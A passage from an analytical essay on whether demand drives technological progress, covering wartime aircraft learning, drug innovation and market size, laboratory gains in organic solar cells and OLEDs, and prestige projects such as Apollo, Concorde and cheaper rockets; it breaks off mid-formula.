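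Mishina calls this "learning by stretching", because the plant improved when it had to produce more than it ever had before. To test the idea, Mishina compared how well cumulative production and the highest monthly output so far explained labour hours. The highest monthly output explained them better, and once the analysis included it, cumulative production had no clear effect of its own. If a plant learns only by stretching, then selling the same number every year will keep it in business but won't help it improve, contrary to the popular explanation of progress.

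A single factory can't establish that as a general rule. Mishina acknowledges that the disruption of preparing for the B-29 might have hidden any learning during the cutback, and Lafond and colleagues report that the B-17 result does not hold across their much larger collection. There is also reason to doubt that cumulative production is the right measure. Benkard found in *Learning and Forgetting* that one commercial aircraft manufacturer's costs did not simply fall as its total output rose. The figures fitted better if the value of past experience faded with time. If so, the timing of orders matters, because a steady flow would keep knowledge fresh, while a long gap after one large order would let it fade.

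*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki 2023) tested the effect of demand pressure on 61 American aircraft plants that made 83 models during the war. The records showed clear signs of reverse causality. Plants that had produced the most by a given month had already been more productive than others over the previous year, presumably because the military gave orders to plants it expected to deliver. This is a reason to be cautious about Lafond and colleagues' labour-hours estimate, which relies heavily on aircraft plants.

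Ilzetzki therefore used only the part of each plant's demand that could be predicted from the output of other plants making the same broad type of aircraft, such as bombers or fighters. Strategy largely determined how many of each type the military wanted. In August 1943, for example, the air force lost 60 of the 376 bombers it sent to raid Schweinfurt, a German city beyond the range of its fighters. The losses convinced commanders that bombers needed escorts, so they wanted more fighters. A fighter plant could then receive more orders for reasons unrelated to its own efficiency.

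On average, a plant that faced 1% more demand became about a third of 1% more productive within a year. Ilzetzki measured productivity as the number of aircraft a plant made with a given amount of labour and factory space. The result barely changed after allowing for investment in equipment. Plants that initially used their buildings most intensively gained 60% to 100% more than the others. In the version published in 2024, Ilzetzki reports that plants responded by improving their production methods, using more subcontractors and reducing absenteeism, mainly where capacity was tightest.

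The busiest plants might have differed from the rest in other ways. They were older, for instance, but the gap grew slightly when Ilzetzki controlled for age. The finding supports Mishina's view that pressure matters, using data from most of an industry instead of one factory. Cumulative experience may also have helped, but current and cumulative production moved too closely together in these plants for Ilzetzki to separate their effects reliably.

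### Market size and invention

Making an existing aircraft more cheaply is different from inventing a better one. The older debate between demand pull and *technology push* is about whether demand also leads to new inventions. Technology push is the view that advances in science and engineering determine what people invent. Schmookler compared patents on equipment for railways and other industries with those industries' spending on equipment. The two tended to rise and fall together, and spending often changed direction first. Schmookler took this as a sign that sales led to invention.

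Mowery and Rosenberg objected that researchers in this literature had defined demand too loosely. Another problem was that a good invention creates its own market. Acemoglu and Linn note in *Market Size in Innovation* (2004) that Schmookler and several later researchers lacked a change in market size that the inventions themselves hadn't caused, and they set out to find one for medicines.

They begin with a model that gives both demand and science a role. Companies spend money on research until the value of the next drug just covers the cost of finding it. With simplified symbols, their result is

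n = δπ − r

where n is the number of new drugs of a given type each year, π is the yearly profit from the best existing one and r is the interest rate. The remaining term, δ, is the number of new drugs that one dollar of research produces. Profit rises in proportion to what patients spend, so π stands for demand and δ for scientific opportunity. If the formula gives a negative number, nobody does any research.

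Suppose finding a new drug takes $2 billion of research on average, the best drug earns $400 million a year and the interest rate is 5%. Companies will introduce 400/2,000 − 0.05 = 0.15 new drugs a year, or one about every seven years. If the market doubles, the rate rises to 0.35, or one about every three years. The rate also rises to 0.35 if the market stays the same and a scientific advance halves the cost of research. If the cost instead rises to $8 billion, the rate falls to zero. Patients will keep buying the old drug, but nobody will try to improve it. In this simple model, a technology can have plenty of customers and still stop improving.

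Acemoglu and Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers to estimate how much demand mattered. They calculated the potential market for each category of drug over about thirty years from changes in the size and income of the age groups that used it. As the baby boomers grew older, the markets for drugs that young people used shrank and those for drugs that middle-aged people used grew. Drug discoveries in the 1980s did not influence how many children people had in the 1950s, so reverse causality is much less of a worry.

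A 1% larger potential market led to about 4% more new drugs, not counting generics. The increase was 4% to 6% for new molecular entities, which are drugs whose active ingredients were new to the American market. Because a 1% increase in the potential market went with an increase of about 4% in actual sales, new drugs grew roughly in proportion to actual sales. The results held when Acemoglu and Linn allowed for various changes in scientific opportunity, such as advances in biotechnology.

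The timing suggests that companies anticipated demand. New molecular entities responded most strongly to the current market and to the market five years later. Since a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to go from research to approval, Acemoglu and Linn infer that research responded to demand companies expected 10 to 20 years ahead. Drug companies can forecast the number of sixty-year-olds better than most industries can forecast their customers, so demand may have a weaker effect on research in industries where future demand is less certain.

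In medicine, extra demand seems to increase clinical trials more than basic research. Acemoglu and Linn describe a study by Amy Finkelstein of three American policies that made certain vaccines more profitable, including a 1991 recommendation to vaccinate all infants against hepatitis B. Companies then ran more clinical trials of new vaccines against those diseases. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research: Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry* (2021), studied Medicare Part D, which began to cover prescription drugs for older Americans in 2006. They found no causal relationship between market size and biomedical research over the next decade. In the model's terms, the larger market increased π but did not lead scientists to do more of the research that might eventually increase δ.

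Demand can also change which aspect of a product improves. David Popp found in 2002 that inventors patented more energy-saving technology when energy prices were high. Acemoglu and Linn also cite a study of air conditioners by Newell, Jaffe and Stavins. Between 1960 and 1980, the typical air conditioner at Sears, the American retailer, became much cheaper but not much more efficient. During the 1980s its cost changed little but its efficiency rose considerably, which Newell and colleagues attributed to higher energy prices. Someone tracking only cost would have missed that manufacturers were now improving efficiency, which customers had come to care about more.

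Wind power in California is a counterexample. In the early 1980s, generous subsidies created a large market for turbines there. Gregory Nemet reported in 2009 that inventors filed far fewer highly cited patents, a common measure of important inventions, just as this market was booming. One explanation Nemet offers is that the industry had quickly settled on a single design, which left little room for anything very different. Manufacturers could still make many small improvements to that design, which patent citations measure poorly. But the case suggests that strong demand can reward companies for refining what they already sell instead of looking for its successor.

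### From extra orders to lasting progress

The wartime studies are the best evidence that extra orders can lower costs, but the customer was a government at war. Many of its contracts repaid a manufacturer's costs plus a fixed fee, so a firm gained little directly by saving money. Commercial customers usually give a company a stronger reason to cut costs, but they can also stop buying when they have enough, whereas aircraft makers in 1943 could sell everything they built. The effect of commercial demand could therefore be larger or smaller than that of wartime orders. The demand in the drug studies is closer to commercial demand, since patients and insurers pay for medicines because they are useful. But drug companies can usually patent their products, and many other industries have weaker protection against imitation.

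The wartime studies also cover only about five years. Ilzetzki could not tell how long the productivity gains lasted, because the estimates became too imprecise as plants dropped out of the data. One hint of a longer effect is that plants that built many aircraft during the war patented more in the following decade, but only if they had been among those working closest to capacity.

A lasting gain is not the same as continuing improvement. If Ilzetzki's estimate held for much larger changes and outside wartime, doubling a plant's orders would make it about 26% more productive, but only once. Further gains from this effect would require orders to keep growing, by about a third every year for a 10% annual improvement.

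Most of the wartime factories were also making fixed designs, so we can't tell from their records whether extra orders lead to better designs. According to Lafond and colleagues, Boeing froze the basic design of the B-17 after building 134 of the 6,981 it eventually made. Acemoglu and Linn studied new drugs over about thirty years, but they counted approvals and didn't measure how much better each drug was than the last. If each new drug for a disease added less benefit than the one before, approvals could keep rising while treatment hardly improved.

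## Can technologies improve quickly without customers?

Boeing could learn from building thousands of B-17s only because the air force already wanted them. Many technologies spend years in laboratories before they are good enough for anyone to buy, and until then no sales can pay for improvements. Funk and Magee (2015) showed in *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* that some still improve very quickly during those years, which means fast progress does not always depend on customers.

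### Thirteen technologies with hardly any sales

Funk and Magee found 13 technologies in which some measure of cost or performance had improved by more than 10% a year even though companies had produced little or nothing for sale. Funk later discussed several of them in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. They include transistors, solar cells and displays that use organic (carbon-based) materials, solar cells and displays that use tiny semiconductor crystals called quantum dots, and quantum computers. They also include two electronic components, superconducting Josephson junctions and resistive memory.

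Even at the minimum rate of 10% a year, a technology becomes twice as good in a little over seven years, so a laboratory can make a lot of progress before anyone has a product to sell.

These cases don't fit Wright's law in its usual form, which predicts no improvement while production stands still. Defenders of the law could count prototypes instead of products, since laboratories make many of them. According to Linköping University's *LiU researchers push the boundaries of organic solar cells*, one researcher investigated more than 100 combinations of materials for a single 2026 study. But if prototypes counted, the amount of experience would depend on research budgets, not on customer orders.

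These technologies could improve quickly without sales, but presumably not without funding for experiments. In the Issues in Science and Technology essay, Funk notes that American governments at every level support science and that universities receive the largest share.

### New materials, better processes and smaller parts

Funk and Magee found that laboratories achieved these improvements by creating new materials, changing the processes for making them, and shrinking the important features of devices.

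Organic light-emitting diodes (OLEDs) are thin films that glow when a current passes through them. The molecules in the film determine how much of the electricity becomes light, so a chemist who designs a better molecule can improve an OLED display before any factory exists. Funk credits new materials with most of the rapid improvement in organic displays, transistors and solar cells, as well as in quantum computers.

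A recent experiment on organic solar cells shows what one such step involves. These cells waste energy partly because their molecules vibrate. *Interchain supramolecular interactions drive nearly 21% efficiency organic solar cells* (Gao, Hai and colleagues, 2026) describes a molecule designed to waste less energy by being stiffer, with rigid rings of four carbon atoms attached. Cells that used the new molecule alone converted 19.63% of the sunlight's energy into electricity, compared with 19.85% for an established molecule. But the two molecules locked together when mixed in equal parts, and cells that used the mixture reached 20.93%, or 20.74% in a certified measurement. The gain was only about one percentage point, but a laboratory can repeat this kind of work many times without selling anything.

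Process changes affect how researchers make a material rather than what it is made of. The colour of a quantum dot depends on its size, so a method that grows dots of more uniform size can give a display purer colours even if the ingredients stay the same. In practice, process changes are hard to separate from the creation of new materials, because a new material often needs a new process.

A Josephson junction, which can act as a very fast switch, consists of two superconductors (materials that carry current without resistance) separated by a thin barrier. Engineers improved these junctions mainly by shrinking their active parts, much as chipmakers do with transistors. Most of the progress in resistive memory, which stores data by changing a material's electrical resistance, also came from smaller cells.

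Engineers who shrink such devices can borrow tools and methods that chipmakers developed with money from selling ordinary chips. A technology with no market of its own could therefore improve partly because of demand for other products, and counting its own years of production would not reveal this.

*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* offers a more general explanation of how progress can spread between fields. In its model, inventors combine existing ideas, including ideas from other fields, and each success adds to the ideas available for the next attempt, so performance improves exponentially. The improvement rate depends at least partly on technical features of the design, such as how strongly its components interact. If changing one component disrupts many others, fewer new ideas will work. The amount of effort in the field is not important in the model.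 The simulation rests on many assumptions, so it shows that rapid progress without customers is possible in theory, but not how often it happens.

### A sample of fast starters

Funk and Magee chose technologies that had improved, which was reasonable because they wanted to explain how improvement occurs before commercial production. But this makes their cases unsuitable for judging whether customers make progress more likely.

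The search that found these 13 cases looked for rapid improvement, so it missed any technologies that stayed in laboratories and barely improved. If there were 87 of those, 13% of the technologies without customers improved quickly. Customers would then look important if 40% of technologies with customers improved quickly and like a handicap if 5% did, and the 13 cases are consistent with either figure.

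Another limitation is that Funk and Magee observed most of these technologies at an early stage, when there is often a lot of room for improvement. A solar cell can triple its efficiency from 3% to 9%, but a cell already at 40% can't triple, because no cell can turn more than 100% of sunlight into electricity. Early progress therefore can't show whether a technology will keep improving for decades. Longer histories, such as those of particle accelerators and superconducting temperature records, are more useful for that.

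The later histories of the 13 technologies provide a partial test. Organic displays and organic solar cells are a good comparison because both use carbon-based materials and improved quickly before they had many customers, but only the displays later reached a mass market.

### Organic displays after they found buyers

Manufacturers shipped 836 million OLED smartphone panels in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in OLED-Info's *AMOLED smartphone display shipments are expected to decline by 7% in 2026*. Omdia expected shipments to fall to 778 million in 2026, mainly because of expensive memory chips and a weak economy. Samsung Display alone had OLED revenue of $25.6 billion in 2024, according to the research firm UBI Research.

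The panels have also become cheaper. OLED-Info reports that falling production prices have led phone makers to choose flexible panels over the older rigid kind. Chang Ho Noh, an analyst at UBI Research, expected China's shipments of flexible panels to grow but its revenue from them to decline, because selling prices would keep falling.

Falling OLED panel prices are weaker evidence of technical progress than they seem, because competition can reduce prices by squeezing profits. Such competition has grown. According to UBI Research's *Q1 '26 Market Tracker*, Chinese manufacturers increased their share of panel shipments from about 47% in 2024 to more than half in 2025. Price also doesn't measure how much light a panel produces per watt or how long it lasts, the kinds of properties laboratories were improving before the market existed. OLEDs have probably continued to improve since people began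 buying them, but we can't tell how fast from prices alone.

OLEDs improved first and became a mass-market product later, which seems to be a common pattern. *Exploring the relationship between technological improvement and innovation diffusion* found that products from faster-improving fields generally spread faster. Someone who looks at today's demand for OLEDs may therefore credit customers with progress that happened before they arrived.

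### Organic solar cells without a mass market

Two companies tried to create a market for organic solar cells. Konarka, an American company, made a one-square-centimetre cell with 8.3% efficiency, a world record for organic cells at the time. It believed the result would open up large-scale commercial opportunities (PV Tech, *NREL validates Konarka’s 8.3% ‘Power Plastic’ efficiency record*). In March 2012 its German competitor Heliatek opened a €14 million plant in Dresden, some months before it expected to have products for sale (PV Tech, *Heliatek starts €14 million roll-to-roll OPV production plant*, 2012). Konarka announced its bankruptcy about three months later, and its German subsidiary filed for insolvency the month after that (pv magazine, *Belectric plans organic PV production in Germany*, 2012).

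The cells kept improving anyway. Efficiency rose from a record 11.1% at the end of 2012 to the 20.74% that Gao and colleagues reported in March 2026, an improvement of about 5% a year for 13 years. Linköping University describes a rise from around 10% to over 20% in ten years, or about 7% a year. Both rates are below the 10% that Funk and Magee required, so progress continued but slowed.

Organic cells could hardly have kept improving at their early rate, however many people had wanted to buy them, and this explains the slowdown more simply than a lack of customers does. If their efficiency had kept rising by 10% a year from 11.1%, it would have reached about 39% by March 2026. The best silicon cell in the June 2026 list reported in pv magazine's *All solar cell efficiencies at a glance* (2026) has an efficiency of 28.1%, and a cell that combines silicon with perovskite, another light-absorbing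 material, reaches 35.2%.

Organic cells can be compared with silicon cells, which have an enormous market. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)* (Green, Dunlop and colleagues, 2025) lists a silicon cell that had reached 25.0% efficiency by March 1999. The table shows how efficiency has changed since then for silicon cells, and since 2012 for organic cells.

| Type of cell | Earlier efficiency | Later efficiency | Improvement per year |
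|---|---|---|---|
| Organic, best laboratory cell | 11.1% (end of 2012) | 20.74% (March 2026) | About 5% |
| Organic, about 1 cm² | 8.3% (before mid-2012) | 15.8% (June 2023) | At most 6% |
| Silicon, best cell | 25.0% (March 1999) | 28.1% (June 2026) | About 0.4% |

By this measure, the technology without a mass market improved more than ten times as fast as silicon, which has one. Silicon cells started much closer to their limit, so efficiency is a poor measure of what customers contribute, and the gap doesn't mean that customers slow progress down.

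Silicon cells have improved far more than organic cells in ways that matter to buyers. In Baumgärtner and Farmer's data, the cost of solar panels falls by about 12% a year. The silicon cell of 1999 measured 4 square centimetres, while the one with 28.1% efficiency measures 140. Organic cells lose much of their efficiency when they are made larger. Green and colleagues list 15.8% for a cell of about one square centimetre and 14.5% for a group of connected cells covering 204 square centimetres, both well below the laboratory record. These figures also cover only initial performance, so a cell that decays quickly in sunlight could still score well.

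A company that sells products can't ignore how long they last. When the solar firm Belectric set up a new company to produce organic cells in Germany after Konarka's collapse, the new company's first development goal was a longer service life, according to pv magazine. Thirteen years later, *Device Performance of Emerging Photovoltaic Materials (Version 6)* (2025), a review of organic and several other new kinds of solar cell, still found inconsistent progress in mechanical robustness and stability. According to the review, the field had yet to speed up the move from laboratory demonstrations to widespread use.

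Perhaps laboratories can keep raising a headline number for many years without customers, while customers mainly push companies to make a product cheap, large and durable. This pattern would fit the history of American air conditioners, which became more efficient when buyers had more reason to care about energy use. But two kinds of solar cell are too few to establish the pattern, especially since organic materials may be harder to make durable.

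Organic materials are also used in newer designs. In July 2026, Chinese researchers reported a certified efficiency of 28.04%, almost equal to the silicon record, for a cell that stacks an organic layer with a perovskite one (Chinese Academy of Sciences, *Chinese Scientists Set World Record for Solar Cell Efficiency*, 2026). A field without a mass market can therefore start a new S-curve too, although this gain is partly due to perovskites.

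Several other technologies among the 13 were slow to produce successful new companies. Funk examined 143 private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars each, most founded between 2002 and 2012. None was built on quantum dots, superconductors or quantum computers. But this is a narrow test of whether a market exists, because it leaves out businesses within established companies, such as Samsung's OLED business.

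### Were the researchers expecting customers?

A defender of market pull can reply that companies and governments paid for research into organic displays because they expected people to buy better screens one day. On this view, expected sales led to the improvement before any sales had taken place.

Expected future demand may have driven some of this progress. Acemoglu and Linn found that drug companies seemed to respond to demand they expected 10 to 20 years ahead. Heliatek and its investors were clearly counting on future buyers, and Gao and colleagues mention wearable electronics and solar cells built into buildings as possible uses of their work. But scientists routinely mention applications when they describe their research, so these mentions don't show that they would have stopped if the applications had looked less promising. The Linköping University study's main funders were the Swedish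 Research Council, a science prize and a Swedish government research programme. They may also have valued the science for its own sake.

Expected customers also often fail to appear, so a forecaster who treats expected demand as actual demand will overestimate sales in many cases. Funk looked for sales figures for the breakthrough technologies that MIT Technology Review had predicted between 2001 and 2005. This is a fairer sample than the 13, because the magazine chose its list without knowing how each technology would turn out. Of the 33 technologies for which Funk could find figures, 14 had annual sales below $100 million and only 5 had sales above $5 billion. The magazine's choices are an imperfect guide to what investors expected, and low sales don't mean that a technology failed to improve.

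Mowery and Rosenberg's complaint about loose definitions applies here too. If any hope of future use counts as demand, almost every technology has demand, including those that never improve. Expected demand is a useful explanation only if researchers can measure it separately from sales and technical progress.

Researchers could isolate the effect of expected demand by looking for news that changes expectations before anyone buys anything. Suppose a government promises to subsidise a new kind of battery in five years, then loses an election, and its successor cancels the plan. If companies start more battery research after the promise and cut it after the cancellation, expected demand must have been responsible, since there were never any sales. To isolate the effect of actual demand, researchers need cases where sales jump without warning, as they did with the wartime orders that Lafond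 and colleagues studied. Even then, a surprise order may lead a company to expect more orders, so it helps to look at contracts that both sides know will not continue.

Konarka's bankruptcy is a rough test of whether progress in organic solar cells depended on investors' hopes for quick sales. The bankruptcy should have made the cells look like a worse investment, yet their efficiency nearly doubled over the following 13 years, which suggests that progress did not depend on those hopes. The rate of improvement did fall, but the cells also had less room left to improve, so we can't tell whether fading commercial hopes contributed.

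Comparing research with different backers would also help. If expected sales matter, company laboratories should respond strongly to bad news about the market, while university groups with public grants should respond less. In *The sources of innovation*, von Hippel (1988) examined the related question of whether the people who expect to profit most from an innovation are the ones who make it. Comparing backers could show that expected profit influences who does the research. To show that it also keeps a technology improving, researchers would have to record expectations at the start and follow performance for decades, including in fields where the expected customers never arrived.

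## What became of technologies built for national prestige?

Organic solar cells kept improving for years with small research budgets and hardly any customers. Apollo had no customers either, and it had one of the largest budgets of any civilian project in history, but it ended after six Moon landings. Scholl argues that a project meant to impress the world has little reason to continue once it has succeeded. Alternatively, governments may have cut funding for reasons unrelated to prestige, or flying to the Moon and flying faster than sound may be so difficult that each further improvement costs more than anyone will pay.

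### Apollo and Artemis

In April 1961 President Kennedy asked whether the United States could beat the Soviet Union to the Moon. He wanted a space programme with "dramatic results in which we could win", an unusually plain statement of a prestige motive for a government. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total cost of the Apollo Moon programme at $25.8 billion between 1960 and 1973, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. The budget of NASA, the American space agency, rose and fell with Apollo.

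| Year | NASA's share of federal spending | NASA's budget in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 0.76% | $15 billion |
| 1966 | 4.41% | $65 billion |
| 1969 (first landing) | 2.31% | $43 billion |
| 1972 (last landing) | 1.48% | $30 billion |
| 1975 | 0.98% | $23 billion |
| 2026 | 0.33% | $24 billion |

NASA's budget began to shrink well before the first Moon landing, falling by about a third after inflation between 1966 and 1969. Some decline was normal, because such a project costs most while engineers are designing and building the hardware. But NASA was also failing to get money for missions after Apollo. It estimated that a full programme of new missions using Apollo hardware would need $450 million in 1967, and the government allocated $80 million. In 1973, NASA stated in its budget proposal that "the planned objectives of the Apollo program have been accomplished" and requested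 no further funding for Apollo.

Apollo's performance was still improving quickly when the landings stopped. The first crew to land, in July 1969, spent less than 22 hours on the surface and brought back about 22 kilograms of rock and soil. The last crew, in December 1972, stayed for 75 hours, drove an electric car and brought back about 110 kilograms. A technology at its physical limit does not improve like that, so such a limit is a poor explanation for why the landings stopped.

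Lack of money is a better explanation, but the United States did keep paying for human spaceflight for fifty years, though not for people to go any further than they had already been. From 1974 onwards, NASA received between about $22 billion and $36 billion a year in 2025 dollars. Much of this paid for the Space Shuttle and the International Space Station, which kept astronauts within a few hundred kilometres of the ground.

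In April 2026, four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II, the first crewed flight of NASA's current lunar programme. They reached 252,756 miles from Earth, breaking the record Apollo 13 set in 1970 by less than 2% (NASA, 2026). Distance is a crude measure of progress because it depends mostly on the route and the Moon's position. Artemis has yet to match Apollo's more demanding achievement of landing people on the Moon.

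The next mission, Artemis III, will not land on the Moon either, because NASA changed its plans in February 2026. The crew will instead practise docking with commercially built landers in Earth orbit. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the flight is on track for mid-2027, but NASA had not announced a firm date by late October, according to Wall's *NASA lays out plan for Artemis 3 moon-lander test flight* (2026). NASA hopes to land a crew in 2028. It will choose between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin once tests show which is better, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

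Artemis has far less money than Apollo had. In *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, Dreier (2026) calculates that Apollo had cost about $290 billion in 2025 dollars by its first landing, while Artemis will have cost about $105 billion if it lands in 2028. Apollo's funding peaked at about $42 billion a year, while Artemis has averaged about $6 billion. Dreier thinks the lower funding helps explain why Artemis is taking so long. NASA also has fewer permanent staff, about 14,000 compared with nearly 35,000 in 1964, and it lost about a fifth of its workforce in 2025.

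The comparison partly favours Artemis, because NASA can now buy some of what it needs from private companies at a fixed price, which it could not do in the 1960s. But it had to develop a new rocket and a new capsule, since the last of Apollo's Saturn V rockets flew in 1973. Benkard found that an aircraft manufacturer's experience loses value with time, and the loss is probably greater over a fifty-year gap.

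### Supersonic airliners

When Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, they expected development to cost about £150 million to £170 million. It eventually cost well over £1 billion, though inflation accounts for part of the increase. By the late 1960s airlines had taken options on more than 70 aircraft, but the options did not commit them to buy, and Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in January 1973. Only 14 Concordes went into service, all with British Airways and Air France. The Soviet equivalent, the Tu-144, did even worse, making only 55 scheduled passenger flights.

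Some passengers valued the speed enough to pay high fares, and British Airways later made an operating profit on its Concorde flights, although it did not have to repay what the two governments had spent on development. But the fleet was too small to justify paying for a better model, so the manufacturers abandoned plans for a quieter Concorde with a longer range.

The American supersonic airliner never flew. Kennedy announced the programme in 1963, and the government agreed to pay most of the development cost. Boeing won the competition in 1966 with a titanium airliner that would carry almost 300 people at 2.7 times the speed of sound. This was far more ambitious than Concorde, which carried about 100 people at twice the speed of sound. Boeing had planned to use pivoting wings, but they made the aircraft too heavy, and the company had to start again with a fixed wing. Congress ended the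 funding in March 1971, after the government had spent roughly $1 billion and before Boeing had finished a prototype.

Physics explains Concorde's fate much better than it explains Apollo's. An aircraft in level flight needs enough thrust to match its drag. A Boeing 747 produces about 17 times as much lift as drag, while Concorde at cruising speed produced only about 7 times as much. Concorde therefore needed about 2.4 times as much thrust for each tonne of aircraft. Its engines were unusually efficient at that speed, which made up for part of the difference, but it still burned roughly three times as much fuel per passenger as a 747. The sharp rise in oil prices in 1973 made this a bigger disadvantage.

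Noise reduced the market further. An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In 1964 the American government deliberately produced 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with them. *U.S. Paves Way for Supersonic Flight Over Land* (Maharishi, 2026) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil supersonic flight over American land in 1973 because opinion surveys showed that people worried about the noise. Supersonic airliners could then save time only on routes mostly over water.

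The ban may soon end. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) proposes to replace it with a limit on noise. Under the proposed rule, a sonic boom could raise the air pressure at ground level by no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot, according to DLA Piper's *Proposed FAA rule would allow civil supersonic flight* (2026). Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, about 18 times the proposed limit.

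One way to meet the limit is to fly high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards, and in the right conditions they never reach the ground. Another way is to change the aircraft's shape. NASA's experimental X-59 has a very long, thin nose that spreads out the shock waves, so people below should hear a soft thump. In its first year the X-59 made 41 flights and reached 1.53 times the speed of sound (Comoglio, 2026, *NASA X-59 Reaches Mach 1.53 in First Year of Flight Testing*).

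Aerion, one of several private companies that have tried to revive supersonic travel, wanted to build the kind of small business jet that Scholl thinks could have come before Concorde. The American company said it had orders worth more than $11 billion, but it could not raise enough money to begin production and closed in 2021. This is only one company, and the ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force, but it shows that supersonic aircraft can fail even when a government isn't building them for prestige.

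Scholl's own company, Boom, has got further. The FAA authorised supersonic tests of its small demonstrator in 2024 and of an aircraft from another company, Hermeus, in 2026 (Weitering, 2026, *FAA Proposes Noise Rule for Supersonic Flight Over Land*). In November 2026 Boom first ran the core of the engine for its planned airliner, Overture. The same core will drive turbines that Boom wants to sell to AI data centres (Kardoudi, 2026, *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core*). Boom plans to sell the turbines first, so customers who want electricity may pay for much of the engine's early development.

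Boom's Overture would carry 60 to 80 passengers at about 1,800 km/h, compared with about 2,150 km/h for Concorde, according to InternetUA's *Надзвукові пасажирські польоти можуть повернутися* (2026). Even if Boom succeeds, its passengers will fly about 16% slower than Concorde's did in 1976. Overture would improve on Concorde's noise and fuel use, which limited the market for Concorde. It is also likely to arrive late. United Airlines has agreed to buy Overture if it meets certain conditions, but United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said in October that the aircraft would not be ready in 2029 as planned (EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026)).

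### Cheaper rockets

Launch costs are a better test than Apollo or Concorde because they stalled for decades under state programmes and then fell sharply. *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (2018), by NASA engineer Harry Jones, compares the cost per kilogram of reaching low Earth orbit.

| Launcher | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Average of launches, 1970 to 2000 | $18,500 |
| Space Shuttle | $54,500 |
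| SpaceX's Falcon 9 | $2,720 |
| SpaceX's Falcon Heavy | $1,400 |

The figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. The Shuttle figure includes the programme's overheads and the cost of carrying a crew. The Falcon 9 figure is the list price of $62 million divided by the rocket's maximum load, which it can carry only if SpaceX does not recover the first stage. With a more realistic load of about 17 tonnes, the cost is about $3,600 per kilogram, still only a fifth of the average for 1970 to 2000.

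Much of this fall came before SpaceX could reuse its rockets, although people usually credit reusability for it. The first Falcon 9s, in 2010, were thrown away after one flight and already cost only about $5,000 per kilogram. SpaceX did not land a first stage until December 2015. The Shuttle was largely reusable, yet it was the most expensive launcher in the table. NASA had planned to fly it dozens of times a year, but preparing it for each flight took so much work that it flew only 135 times in 30 years.

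Physics makes launching things difficult, but that did not prevent the cost from falling. To see why, consider the rocket equation, which gives the ratio between a rocket's mass when full of propellant and its mass when empty:

m₀/m₁ = exp(Δv/vₑ)

Here Δv is the total change in speed the rocket needs and vₑ is its exhaust speed. Reaching orbit takes about 9.4 km/s, including losses to gravity and air resistance. If the exhaust leaves at 3.4 km/s, the ratio is about 16, so a single-stage rocket would be 94% propellant at launch, leaving 6% for the engines, tanks and payload. Raising the exhaust speed by 10%, which would be very hard with chemical fuels, would increase that 6% to about 8%.

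Propellant accounts for less than 1% of the price of a Falcon 9 launch, and most of the rest pays for hardware and labour. SpaceX could therefore make launches much cheaper without finding a much better way to burn propellant. Hoerr had argued that this was possible. Turner concluded in The Space Review that a Moore's law for launches was unlikely, having heard from a naval propulsion researcher that "there are no quantum leaps in combustion". The researcher was right about combustion, but that did not rule out much cheaper launches.

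SpaceX's most important early customer was the US government rather than a private company. NASA gave SpaceX about $396 million to help develop the Falcon 9 and a cargo capsule. In December 2008, before the rocket had flown, NASA also ordered 12 deliveries to the space station for $1.6 billion. NASA later estimated that developing the Falcon 9 in the agency's usual way would have cost about $4 billion, while SpaceX said it had spent about $300 million.

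The difference between the Shuttle and the Falcon 9 therefore comes partly from how NASA spent its money. For the Shuttle, NASA specified the design and covered the costs. For the cargo flights, it agreed a fixed price for a service, so SpaceX could keep whatever it saved. The distinction still matters. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2022 that each of the agency's own Space Launch System rockets, which launch Artemis crews, would cost about $2.2 billion. Each can lift about 95 tonnes into low orbit, at roughly $23,000 per kilogram. That is more than even the average for 1970 to 2000, although NASA designed the rocket to reach the Moon rather than low orbit.

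Private demand became more important later. The satellite operator SES was the first customer to fly on a reused Falcon 9 booster, in March 2017. By 2024, about two-thirds of Falcon launches carried satellites for Starlink, SpaceX's own internet service, which has millions of paying subscribers. These subscribers are a clear example of market pull, but most signed up after launches had become cheap, so they can't have paid for the original fall in cost.

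SpaceX has not passed all of its later savings on to other companies. In 2020 its executives put the company's own cost for a Falcon 9 flight with a reused booster at $15 million to $28 million, yet the list price had risen to about $70 million by 2024. Prices would therefore show a plateau even if SpaceX's costs were still falling.

### How long spacecraft last

Exploration spacecraft are another useful comparison because governments pay for almost all of them, but for many reasons besides prestige. Progress was very fast while the United States and the Soviet Union raced each other. *How Predictable is Space Exploration?* (Howell, 2020) includes trend lines for that period in which the lifespans of American craft double every 2.6 years and those of Soviet craft every 3.7 years. Both countries started with craft that lasted only a few days. The Soviet line begins higher, but the American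 one overtakes it in about 1965.

These trends date each craft by the year it stopped working, so they have the same flaw as the work of Berleant and colleagues. Data from that work suggest that progress slowed after 1990. If the slowdown is real, it looks like progress continued more slowly after a prestige race ended, rather than stopping completely. Berleant and colleagues also found that the lifespans of satellites, which have many more commercial buyers, doubled only every 12 to 15 years. But they had to leave out the 43% of satellites that were still in orbit, including many that no longer worked, so it would be unwise to conclude much from this result.

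Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2021), in *Spacecraft for Deep Space Exploration*, tested whether NASA's budget helps to explain the trend. They dated each craft by its launch, which avoids the earlier problem, and stopped at 1999 because nearly all the craft launched by then had stopped working. For each year they took the longest lifespan among the craft launched and fitted this model:

log₂L = α + β₁t + β₂log₂S

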